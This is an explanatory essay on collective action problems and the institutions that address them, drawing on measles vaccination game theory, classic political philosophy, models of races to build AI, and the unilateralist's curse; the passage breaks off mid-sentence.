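# Institutions against selfish and careless actors: evidence from public health, other dangerous technologies and AI

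## Collective action problems and the institutions meant to solve them

Measles is one of the most contagious human viruses, and the United States has had a vaccine against it since 1963. Two doses are about 97% effective. When enough people have had them, the virus can't find enough people to infect to keep spreading, and even those without immunity, such as babies too young for a first dose, are fairly safe. The United States reached that point in 2000, when a panel of outside experts concluded that measles no longer spread continuously inside the country, which health agencies call elimination. On November 17, 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the branch of the World Health Organization that rules on elimination in the Americas, withdrew that status. US infections for 2026 had reached 5,412 by then, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status,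 PAHO says* (2026), compared with fewer than 300 in 2024.

The preceding drop in vaccination looks small. Two-dose coverage among children entering kindergarten fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26 (Michaud, *Measles Elimination Status*, 2026). Over the last of those years, the share of kindergartners with an exemption from one or more vaccines rose from 3.6% to 4.2% (Axios, *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026*, 2026).

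In 2018–19 measles spread through close-knit communities in and around New York City where vaccination rates were low. Officials declared an emergency, made vaccination compulsory, fined parents who refused, kept unvaccinated children out of school and ran a large information campaign. Residents received about 60,000 doses within a few months, and transmission stopped by August 2019. Michaud finds little evidence that Texas, New Mexico or South Carolina took comparable steps in 2025. In January 2026 Ralph Abraham, then deputy director of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said of communities that choose not to vaccinate, "That's their personal freedom." The contrast is only suggestive, because New York took all its measures at once, so nobody can say how much the fines contributed, and its officials had firmer support from Washington than their counterparts had in 2025.

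Still, the contrast suggests that robust plans generally need institutions and cannot rest on individual judgement. A plan that depends on many people is robust if it still gives an acceptable result when some of them are selfish, careless or mistaken. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with some way of applying them, that changes what people can do or the consequences they face. New York's vaccination order was a mandate, which is a legal requirement backed by a penalty or loss of access to something. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. A coordination body is an organisation that sets common rules, shares information or checks conduct across many independent actors. PAHO, for example, reviews each country's measles record every year and can take away a status, but it cannot order anybody to vaccinate.

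The case for institutions that compel cooperation is easy to overstate. Compulsion can cause resentment, and groups sometimes cooperate without a state forcing them to. The people who run institutions may also be as careless or selfish as everyone else.

### Why cooperation fails

In a collective action problem, each person gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. What goes unproduced is usually a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped to produce it. Free-riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives several everyday examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each commuter goes faster by car, but if all drive, each goes slower than if all had taken the bus. Each fisherman does better by trying to catch more from an overfished sea, but if all do this, all do worse.

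Parfit thought that true cases of this kind are rare between two people, who will probably meet again and so have a selfish reason to behave well. They are common among thousands of strangers, because what one person does has almost no effect on what most of the others do. They also do not require much selfishness. The same problem arises when each person does what is best for "his family, or those he loves", as most parents would say they are doing when they decide about a vaccine.

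Governments are the standard answer to collective action problems. In *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, Taylor (1987) writes that the most persuasive justification of the state is the argument that people would fail to supply themselves with public goods without it, though this does not imply that the argument is sound.

Measles fits the definition less neatly than commuting. A vaccinated child gets much of the benefit herself, so refusing vaccination is in her interest only when so many others are vaccinated that she is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. But a successful vaccination programme creates that situation. In Barrett's model in *Global Disease Eradication*, self-interested people never reach the coverage needed to eliminate a disease if vaccination has any downside for them.

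### The herd immunity threshold

How many people have to cooperate? For an infectious disease the question has a numerical answer. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. Suppose that people mix evenly and that a share *p* of them is immune. That share of the contacts that would have passed on the virus now comes to nothing, so one case leads on average to

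R = (1 − *p*) × R0

new cases. An outbreak dwindles if R is below 1, and R reaches 1 when

*p* = 1 − 1/R0.

The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for a disease to stop spreading. Michaud puts the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, so the threshold is between 91.7% and 94.4%. For an R0 of 15, it is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3%.

The 93.3% threshold is the share of people who must be immune, and a few vaccinated people are not. If two doses work 97% of the time and nobody has immunity from an earlier infection, about 96.2% of people must be vaccinated (93.3 ÷ 0.97). Fewer than 4% can then go unvaccinated, whether because of illness, age, forgetfulness or conviction. The exemption rate among American kindergartners is already higher, at 4.2%, although not every exemption covers measles and kindergartners are not the whole population.

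The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that people mix evenly. Unvaccinated people tend to live near one another and attend the same schools and churches. Kindergarten coverage in 2025–26 ranged from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. If a whole community had Idaho's rate, the formula would give roughly four new cases for each case, whatever the national average. In remarks on Canada's loss of elimination status, PAHO's director asked for at least 95% coverage with two doses "across all communities, without exception" (PAHO, 2025).

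### Selfish, careless and mistaken actors

People go unvaccinated for different reasons. A selfish actor relies on others to keep the disease away and avoids the trouble of vaccination. A careless actor does harm through error, ignorance or neglect, without gaining from it, like a parent who loses track of the second dose. A mistaken actor means well and has thought about the matter but has reached the wrong conclusion. Mistaken parents may well outnumber selfish ones in the American outbreaks. Michaud cites 2025 polling by KFF, a health research organisation, in which almost 20% of adults thought it probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles.

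A remedy for selfishness may not work for carelessness or mistaken belief. A fine gives a selfish parent a reason to vaccinate, but it does little for a parent who never noticed the deadline and needs a reminder or a check at the school gate. A parent who believes that the injection will injure her child may pay the fine and trust the authorities less afterwards. Evidence or a doctor she knows might persuade her. Where any one of many well-meaning actors can take a dangerous step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on the most over-optimistic of them (the unilateralist's curse), so better information for most of them may not be enough.

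### Parfit's political and psychological solutions

Parfit classified solutions to collective action problems by what they change. Political solutions change people's situation, either by making the selfish choice impossible, as an inescapable tax does, or by using rewards or penalties to make cooperation the better choice for each person. Parfit noted that a reward scheme that works has to reward everybody, whereas a penalty that works need never be imposed on anyone.

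Psychological solutions change the people, and Parfit distinguished three kinds. In the first, someone's tastes change so that cooperating suits him, as when a fisherman grows lazy and would rather stay ashore. In the second, he becomes disposed to cooperate whether or not it suits him, and a side effect of this change is that he no longer loses by cooperating. In the third, he cooperates and is still worse off for doing so. The group then gets its good outcome, but each person's interest still conflicts with the interest of all.

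Parfit was most interested in psychological changes that were moral, because these could work on any problem of this type. People might become trustworthy enough to keep a promise that binds only if everyone makes it. They might also become reluctant to free-ride, start acting only in ways they could rationally will everyone to act, or come to care more about others. Parfit thought these moral solutions were often better than political ones, partly because they need no enforcement. No state can catch and fine everyone who walks past a stranger in trouble, and the administrative cost of rewarding everyone who stops to help might exceed the benefit.

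Parfit thought that moral solutions, in which people do their share even when it leaves them worse off, are often the only ones within reach, because creating an institution is itself a collective action problem. Somebody has to campaign for a rule, draft it, fund it and enforce it, but the rule benefits those who did none of this as much as those who did. It is therefore a public good, and a selfish person will leave the work to others, which later writers call second-order free-riding. Parfit expected the difficulty to be small in a well-organised democracy, where it may be enough that voters understand the original problem. It is greater between nations, which have no government above them, and greatest where a ruling group opposes the solution. In those cases, a few people willing to do their share at a loss may have to start the institution, after which it may sustain itself.

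Institutions do not replace good motives, because a population of thoroughly selfish people might never build any institutions. But Parfit's preference for moral solutions also has a limit, because he was discussing people who know what cooperation requires and are tempted not to do it. Stronger altruism does not correct a parent who is wrong about the vaccine, and might make her campaign harder against it. Making the harmful choice impossible is the bluntest of the five solutions, but it works on selfish, careless and mistaken people alike, since it does not depend on what they want or believe.

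Parfit considered solutions as blunt as compulsory sterilisation after the second child. His example was overcrowded land, where each couple gains by having more children but all lose if all do. He suggested that a unanimous vote for the policy in a referendum might remove what is horrendous in the compulsion. People can want a rule that binds them if it also binds everyone else. But the argument depends mostly on unanimity, which real mandates rarely have. A vaccine mandate, for example, mainly compels parents who would have voted against it.

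### Designing rules for knaves and devils

The idea of designing rules with the worst participants in mind is much older than the theory of public goods. David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man must be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. Hume thought the maxim was false as a description of people, and he found it strange that it could still be true in politics. He offered two explanations. The first is that people behave worse in groups than alone, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon stops caring what opponents think of him. The second is that in a body that votes by majority, if self-interest sways the majority, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members.

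Hume aimed the maxim at people who hold power, so it covers those who run an institution as well as those who live under it. His remedy was to divide power so that the interest of each part coincides with the public interest. Yet his own example relied partly on virtue. He argued that the House of Commons could have seized all the powers of government, but that the Crown's power to hand out offices, "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", prevented it.

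Immanuel Kant went further in his essay *Perpetual Peace*. He argued that good organisation can set selfish forces against each other so that they cancel out, and that a person who is not morally good is then still forced to be a good citizen. Founding a state is therefore a soluble problem "even for a race of devils, granted that they have intelligence". Kant's argument assumes that selfish people see their own interest clearly and respond to incentives. It does not cover people who misread the rules or forget to lock the laboratory.

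### How individual efforts combine

How much damage one bad participant does depends on how individual efforts combine to produce a result. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had usually assumed that contributions are simply added together, and described two alternatives, in which either the smallest or the largest single contribution determines the outcome. The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinctions to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and added cases of "mutual restraint", where success means that nobody does a certain thing. The examples below come from Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts (2016) reprinted.

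| How efforts combine | What decides the result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Everyone's efforts added together | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort anyone makes | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials |
| Best single effort | The largest effort anyone makes | Deflecting an asteroid |
| One bad act | Whether anyone at all breaks ranks | Non-use of nuclear weapons |

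Selfishness does the least harm when the smallest contribution, the weakest link, determines how much of a public good everyone gets, because anyone who shirks reduces their own benefit along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder in this case than when contributions simply add up, and worse when one best effort is enough, since everyone can wait for someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same ordering in experiments with human participants, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

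Barrett was more optimistic about single best efforts. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, he argued that a country facing an extinction-sized asteroid would gladly pay to deflect it alone. The two views are compatible. If one actor's own benefit exceeds the entire cost, the good will probably be supplied. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, accepts that this incentive exists but adds that leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay, so such goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination.

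The ranking changes when participants are careless or incapable. If the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, one such participant deprives the group only of its own share, and Anomaly remarks that Monaco can ignore climate policy without much consequence. If the outcome depends on the weakest link, one participant can undo everyone's work, even with nothing to gain. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government able to help contain it. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the world could have stopped the disease there afterwards. The weakest link may also lack an incentive to act. Barrett shows that the last country with a disease counts only its own gain from eliminating it, and that its neighbours' immunity already partly protects it. Eradication can then be worth the cost for the world but not for that country,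 which is why Barrett concluded that it will sometimes need very strong international institutions.

When a single bad act can ruin the result, the risk grows with the number of actors. If fifty laboratories each run an independent 1% risk of a disastrous accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. An accident at one laboratory cannot be offset by extra care at the other forty-nine.

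A single technology can fall under more than one of these rules. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of making the AI safe as a single best effort, because one successful project could supply the solution to everyone. It classed the need for each country to refrain from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. It also warned that a race between countries could put speed ahead of safety, in which case one developer's safety solution would not protect anyone from another developer who does not take the time to use it.

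## Models of self-interested actors: vaccination and technology races

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers can use it to work out how much harm selfishness does when nobody makes mistakes. They usually assume that everyone has a selfish aim, calculate how each person would respond to the others, and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. In one such model, of parents deciding about a vaccine, self-interest does little damage as long as the parents' beliefs are accurate. But in another, of teams racing to build a powerful AI, self-interest can make a disaster more likely than not, even if the teams make no mistakes.

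### The vaccination game

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) analyses voluntary vaccination against childhood diseases. Each parent in the model weighs the risk of the vaccine against the risk of the disease, which can harm her child only if the child catches it. Let *r* be the harm she expects from the vaccine divided by the harm she expects from a case of the disease. She vaccinates if *r* is smaller than the chance that her child, left unvaccinated, will ever catch the disease. If *r* is 0.01, she vaccinates when that chance is above 1%.

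That chance depends on other parents. To calculate it, assume that people mix evenly, that children receive the vaccine at birth, that it never fails, that anyone who recovers stays immune, and that the disease has settled at a constant level. Each case then leads to exactly one new case on average. Since it would lead to R0 new cases if nobody were immune, the share of people still open to infection must be 1/R0. Other causes of death strike immune and susceptible people at the same rate, so a share 1/R0 of people go through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease. If a share *p* of children receive the vaccine, everyone who escapes in this way comes from the remaining 1 − *p*. An unvaccinated child therefore escapes with probability (1/R0) ÷ (1 − *p*), and catches the disease with probability

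1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − *p*)).

For measles, with an R0 of 15, an unvaccinated person's chance of eventually being infected is 93.3% if nobody is vaccinated and 66.7% if 80% of people are. It falls to zero when coverage reaches the herd immunity threshold of 93.3%.

As long as the chance of infection is above *r*, more parents vaccinate, and this brings the chance down. When it is below *r*, fewer do. Voluntary coverage settles where the two are equal:

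*p* = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − *r*)).

*Attitudinal analysis of vaccination effects to lead endemic phases* (Ku, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of game to COVID-19. For *r* = 0.1, the equilibrium vaccination coverage is 78% at an R0 of 5 and 89% at an R0 of 10, which agrees with the formula.

For an R0 of 15, the formula gives these results:

| Perceived relative risk (*r*) | Voluntary coverage | Unvaccinated people who catch the disease | Share of all people who catch it |
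|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.3% | 1% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 90% | 60% |

The last column also shows how far coverage falls short of the threshold. At *r* = 0.01 the shortfall rounds to zero, but it is never exactly zero. This is why Bauch and Earn, like Barrett, concluded that self-interest might prevent the eradication of a disease.

In this model, exaggerated fear of the vaccine does far more damage than free-riding. Suppose the vaccine is really a hundredth as bad as the disease (*r* = 0.01). If parents know this, the average harm per person from vaccine and disease together equals 0.01 of a case. If they believe *r* is 0.9, 60% of people catch the disease and the average harm is about sixty times greater. A mandate that brought coverage exactly to the threshold would reduce the average harm by only 7% in the first situation, but by more than 98% in the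 second. The model's case for compulsion therefore rests much more on parents' mistakes than on their selfishness.

The comparison understates the harm of self-interest in two ways. First, everyone in the model who goes without the vaccine has chosen to, whereas in a real outbreak some of the victims are babies too young for it. Second, even a tiny shortfall in vaccination keeps the disease in circulation, so every later generation has to go on vaccinating, whereas eradication would end both the disease and the need for the vaccine.

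Bauch and Earn also found that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more for diseases that spread easily, such as measles and whooping cough. In the formula, this is true of severe scares. If parents come to think the vaccine is as dangerous as the disease, coverage falls to zero, which is a larger drop from 93.3% (at an R0 of 15) than from 80% (at an R0 of 5). Milder scares reduce coverage more for diseases that spread less easily. Raising *r* from almost zero to 0.5 lowers coverage by about 7 percentage points at an R0 of 15 and 20 points at an R0 of 5.

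Researchers disagree to some extent about how easily vaccination recovers after a scare. Bauch and Earn concluded that restoring the old level of coverage is relatively difficult, even if the perceived risk falls a long way. A Harvard team, whose model was reported in Infection Control Today, argued that people respond so strongly to perceived costs that voluntary vaccination recovers easily after an outbreak, although that recovery begins only once people have fallen ill.

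A rule can change people's incentive to vaccinate without changing their beliefs about the vaccine. *Simple economics of vaccination* extends Bauch and Earn's game with a penalty for the unvaccinated, such as a fine or exclusion from public places. In the notation above, a penalty as bad as a fraction *s* of a case of the disease reduces *r* to *r* − *s*. If frightened parents put *r* at 0.5, a penalty worth 0.4 of a case reduces it to 0.1 and raises coverage from 86.7% to 92.6%. A penalty at least as large as *r* makes everyone vaccinate. The calculation assumes that the penalty doesn't affect parents' fear of the vaccine. If compulsion makes them more suspicious, *r* rises and cancels some of the effect.

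### Clustering, altruism, habit and imitation

In Bauch and Earn's game, parents calculate the risks, care only about their own children and mix evenly with everyone else. Real parents differ on each point, and these differences do not all shift vaccination rates in the same direction.

Habit probably raises coverage. Almost 20% of American adults in KFF's polling thought the measles vaccine more dangerous than measles. For them *r* is above 1, so a self-interested parent among them would refuse the vaccine at any level of coverage. Yet more than 92% of American kindergartners have had both doses. Some of these adults have no young children, but others presumably vaccinate anyway, because a doctor recommends it, a school requires it or they have never thought of doing otherwise.

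Altruism also helps. In 2013 Israel gave children an oral polio vaccine largely to protect other people. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* used a survey of 1,015 parents to compare several game models of the campaign. The best-fitting model assumed that parents could have prosocial motives but that only some of them understood how the campaign protected others. Llavador and Roemer found that coverage is higher when parents choose the rule they would want everyone to follow than when each pursues their own interest. Choosing such a rule is close to one of Parfit's moral solutions.

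Imitation can hurt or help vaccination coverage. In the Harvard model, people who relied heavily on anecdotes from their social contacts could reduce vaccination by up to 14% and make a flu-like epidemic four times as large. But *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) identifies a form of imitation that brings coverage close to the best level for the population. Differences of opinion can also help by reducing swings in uptake. *Evolving public perceptions and stability in vaccine uptake* found that these swings are worse when people's perceptions are more alike, and that voluntary coverage can end up anywhere from universal to zero, depending on the benefits and drawbacks of vaccination.

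Contact patterns also affect voluntary vaccination. *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work by Perisic and Bauch in which voluntary vaccination could contain a disease that passed only between a few close contacts. Shi and colleagues then simulated networks of 5,000 people who copied their neighbours. When the burden of vaccination was small compared with that of infection, coverage stayed higher in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts than in networks with a few very well-connected people. As the burden of vaccination rose, coverage collapsed more abruptly in the networks with equal numbers of contacts.

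*Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* (Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball, 2010) models the first years of a free, voluntary vaccination programme against a measles-like disease. The disease is widespread in the first year, so parents of children born then have an interest in vaccinating them. Those vaccinations also protect children born later, and free-riding appears within two to five years. Coverage falls but stays fairly high if the disease is severe. If it is mild, coverage swings widely, and in some years no parent vaccinates. A government that judges a voluntary programme by its first few years may therefore be too optimistic.

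Vaccines that sometimes fail can also give a population more than one equilibrium. Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, studied mpox, against which smallpox vaccines are about 85% effective. Vaccination is hardly worth the trouble when mpox is rare, and its advantage shrinks again when mpox is very common, because even vaccinated people are then likely to meet the virus often enough to catch it eventually. For some parameter values, the model has one equilibrium with substantial vaccination and another with none, and the population's starting point determines which it reaches. Augsburger and colleagues concluded that without a mandated minimum, uptake could easily fall back to zero. However, they assumed that an infection was 2.5 times as bad as vaccination, and people who thought mpox much worse than that would have a stronger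 reason to vaccinate.

### Racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose, and if it doesn't work safely, there is a disaster.

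A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is large, capabilities vary widely, so a team gains little by dropping a precaution.

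Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

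*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

In a race between two teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, *s* is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 2/5 and the risk rises to 60%. Each team is less likely to win when there are more competitors, whatever it does, so it has less to lose by making a victory more dangerous.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to gamble. In this example a team sets its safety at its capability divided by the number of teams. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, and a close race becomes a dangerous one. Armstrong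 and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

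Lower enmity always reduces the danger. In the five-team race where nobody knows any capabilities, halving enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

The race is a pure collective action problem. In the five-team case without information, all five reduce their safety by the same amount, so each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, as it would if all were completely safe. They take on a 60% risk of disaster and gain nothing. A promise of complete safety would not hold by itself. If four teams kept it, the fifth would do best to lower its safety to 0.7, which would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35%. A binding rule would leave every team better off, but it would have to cover all five, and someone would have to check that they complied.

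Better information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Publishing the truth about vaccine risks makes parents who overestimated them more willing to vaccinate, but publishing every team's progress may make a race worse, because a team that learns a rival is close behind becomes less cooperative. Teams still need to know whether rivals are taking precautions, because without that knowledge none of them can rely on an agreement.

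The race model makes the strong assumptions that there is one winner, one moment of decision and one danger, and that every precaution slows a team down. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, object that models of AI development have concentrated on winner-takes-all races. Several AI systems may coexist, with different specialities and prices, as open and proprietary models already do. Institutions and markets can also favour cooperation. Han and colleagues mention shared safety benchmarks, joint efforts to find a system's weaknesses and a proposal to spread extraordinary profits from AI more widely. They add that most models of AI development ignore users, who may refuse a product they don't trust.

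### Media coverage in place of a regulator

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, included those users in a model with no government. Developers choose between safe products, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones. They earn money whenever a user adopts their product. Users lose more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one. A user can always adopt, never adopt, follow a careful news outlet that charges for its reports and is usually right, or follow a free one that is no better than chance. Both developers and users tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

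Media coverage works here by making safety profitable. Suppose that all users follow the careful outlet and that it is right 90% of the time. A safe developer then sells to 90% of users and an unsafe one to 10%. If a sale is worth 0.4, safety brings in an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and a selfish developer will choose it if it costs less than that. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, the extra income falls to 0.08. In the simulations, where not every user follows the careful outlet, cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25, or when the careful outlet was too unreliable or charged too much.

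A bad starting point alone can lead to a bad outcome. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 combinations of starting strategies while keeping costs and the quality of reporting the same. In 38.6% of them, the population ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing to buy. In one example, cooperation lasted when half of the developers were safe at the start and collapsed when 45% were. In a second version of the model, with a limited number of players who occasionally tried a new strategy at random, populations that began with no cooperation regularly escaped this outcome.

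Even effective media coverage works in cycles. Careful reporting drives out unsafe products, so users stop paying for reports and adopt whatever is available. Unsafe developers then return to exploit them, and the reports become worth buying again. Voluntary vaccination has the same weakness. A regulator with secure funding could keep checking products while unsafe ones are rare, though a legislature may also stop paying for inspections that find nothing.

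The model counts only harm to the person who uses the product. A user has a selfish reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks her conversations, but much less reason to avoid one that works well for her and endangers strangers. The disaster in the race model would be this second kind of harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also left biased reporting out of the model, and they wrote that enforcement, mainly by governments, is needed "to ensure safety under all circumstances".

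### When self-interest is enough

Some situations need no compulsion, the simplest being those in which people already gain more than they lose by cooperating. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* (Ntais and Talias, 2026) gives the condition for vaccination. A person vaccinates if the fall in her risk of infection, multiplied by the loss she expects from infection, plus any satisfaction from helping others, exceeds her cost. Free-riding arises only if the cost is greater than this private benefit but smaller than the benefit to everyone together. For the first parents in a new vaccination programme, the private benefit is usually greater than the cost.

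Coordination games, in which each person does best by doing what the others do, are another favourable case. An example is drivers keeping to the same side of the road. Once a rule exists, selfish people follow it without being forced. They may still need a body to choose the rule, and a group can get stuck on a bad one because nobody gains by changing alone. Ntais and Talias point out that vaccination can resemble a coordination game, or a game in which the benefit appears only after enough people contribute, depending on the disease, the vaccine and local norms.

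Repeated dealings can also make selfish people cooperate. Imagine two companies that can share what they learn about safety failures every month. Each earns 3 if both share, 1 if neither does, and 5 if it takes the other's information and gives nothing back. In a single month, withholding is always better. But suppose each company stops sharing for good once the other has withheld. A company that withholds then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later month. Sharing can therefore last if the companies expect at least one further month of dealings on average, which requires at least a one-half chance each month that the dealings will continue.

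This depends on each company noticing when the other withholds, which becomes harder as the number of companies grows. It also depends on there being a next round. A winner-takes-all race has no next round, so the incentive to keep a promise disappears just when breaking it matters most. Han and colleagues' objection to winner-takes-all models is therefore important. If several AI companies expect to compete and trade with one another for decades, self-interest could support much more restraint than the race model allows.

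Otherwise, a rule can make safety the better choice for each team. In the five-team race, a team that breaks a universal agreement gains only 0.045, where a successful project is worth 1. An expected penalty slightly larger than that would remove the temptation, and it would be small compared with a 60% risk of disaster. But the penalty has to come before the race ends, because a disaster may leave nobody to impose it and a successful winner may be too powerful to punish. The rule would therefore have to rely on inspections during the race.

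### From possible mechanisms to real ones

A model can show that a mechanism is possible. In Bauch and Earn's vaccination game, well-informed people do not always vaccinate enough, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a technology race, more knowledge does not always make the race safer. Models can also help researchers identify what to measure, such as the risk parents attribute to a vaccine.

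These models cannot establish how strong the mechanism is in practice. Ku and colleagues calculated that self-interest would take vaccination against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to about 88%, and noted that South Korea's actual rate was close to that. The match is weak evidence of free-riding, because they assumed that *r* was 0.1 and another value would have given a different figure. South Koreans may also have had other reasons to accept or refuse vaccination. Ntais and Talias warn that game theory explains less when people go unvaccinated because they cannot reach a clinic, distrust the authorities or have been misinformed, and they call for models to be calibrated with data.

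Researchers can estimate the inputs to the vaccination game by calculating R0 from outbreaks and asking parents what they fear. But Armstrong and colleagues did not use data from any real AI project to estimate enmity, or the advantage a team gains by dropping a precaution, in their race model. The 60% risk with five teams therefore follows from numbers chosen for an example and is not a forecast.

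## Models of mistaken and unpredictable actors

In Bauch and Earn's vaccination game, the frightened parents all make the same mistake and then act on it rationally. Other models cover people who each make their own mistakes, or whose behaviour nobody can predict. In these models, mistakes and unpredictability are a reason to have institutions even if nobody is selfish.

### The unilateralist's curse

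*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each considers whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide that it would not, but the twentieth decides that it would and goes ahead. The paper uses this case to introduce the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, so that the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the step's value. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

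In their model, *N* agents each consider a step whose true value to everyone is *V*, which none of them knows. Each agent's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and are too high as often as too low. Suppose the step is harmful, so that *V* is negative, and let *p* be the chance that a given agent mistakenly thinks it beneficial. She holds back with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

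*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This is the same calculation as for accidents at fifty laboratories, except that each failure is now an error of judgement. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. An agent acts only if her error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one agent takes the harmful step, for errors of this size and for errors half as large.

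| Number of agents | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Every agent in this model wants only what is best for everyone, so greater altruism, one of Parfit's moral solutions, would change nothing. The agents also have no bias towards optimism. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the true value, but the highest estimate tends to get further above that value, and whether anybody acts depends only on the highest estimate.

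Better information greatly reduces the risk. If every agent becomes twice as accurate, the risk reaches 50% with thirty agents rather than four. But the information has to reach nearly everyone. If nine of ten agents are this accurate and the tenth makes errors four times as large, the risk is 44%, compared with 21% if all ten are this accurate.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the errors are independent. If all the agents relied on the same flawed report, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would stay at 16% however many agents there were. Errors in real groups fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared.

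The clearest historical case in Bostrom and colleagues' paper is the European rabbit in Australia, which many people could have introduced. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He expected little harm, but rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. A current case is the release of AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall these models after release, users can bypass their safeguards, and developers share no standard for deciding when to release one. If five companies have equally dangerous models, the most optimistic company in effect decides for all five. Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models, so this is not a pure example of the curse.

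### When one actor can block a good step

The same mathematics applies when an action needs everyone's agreement. If a step has a true value of +1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. With five agents who can each veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any of which can block a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve the vetoing country's national interest, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of what is good for the world.

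So an institution that cures the first problem by requiring unanimous consent creates the second. The model makes it possible to compare decision rules for five agents whose errors have a standard deviation of 1:

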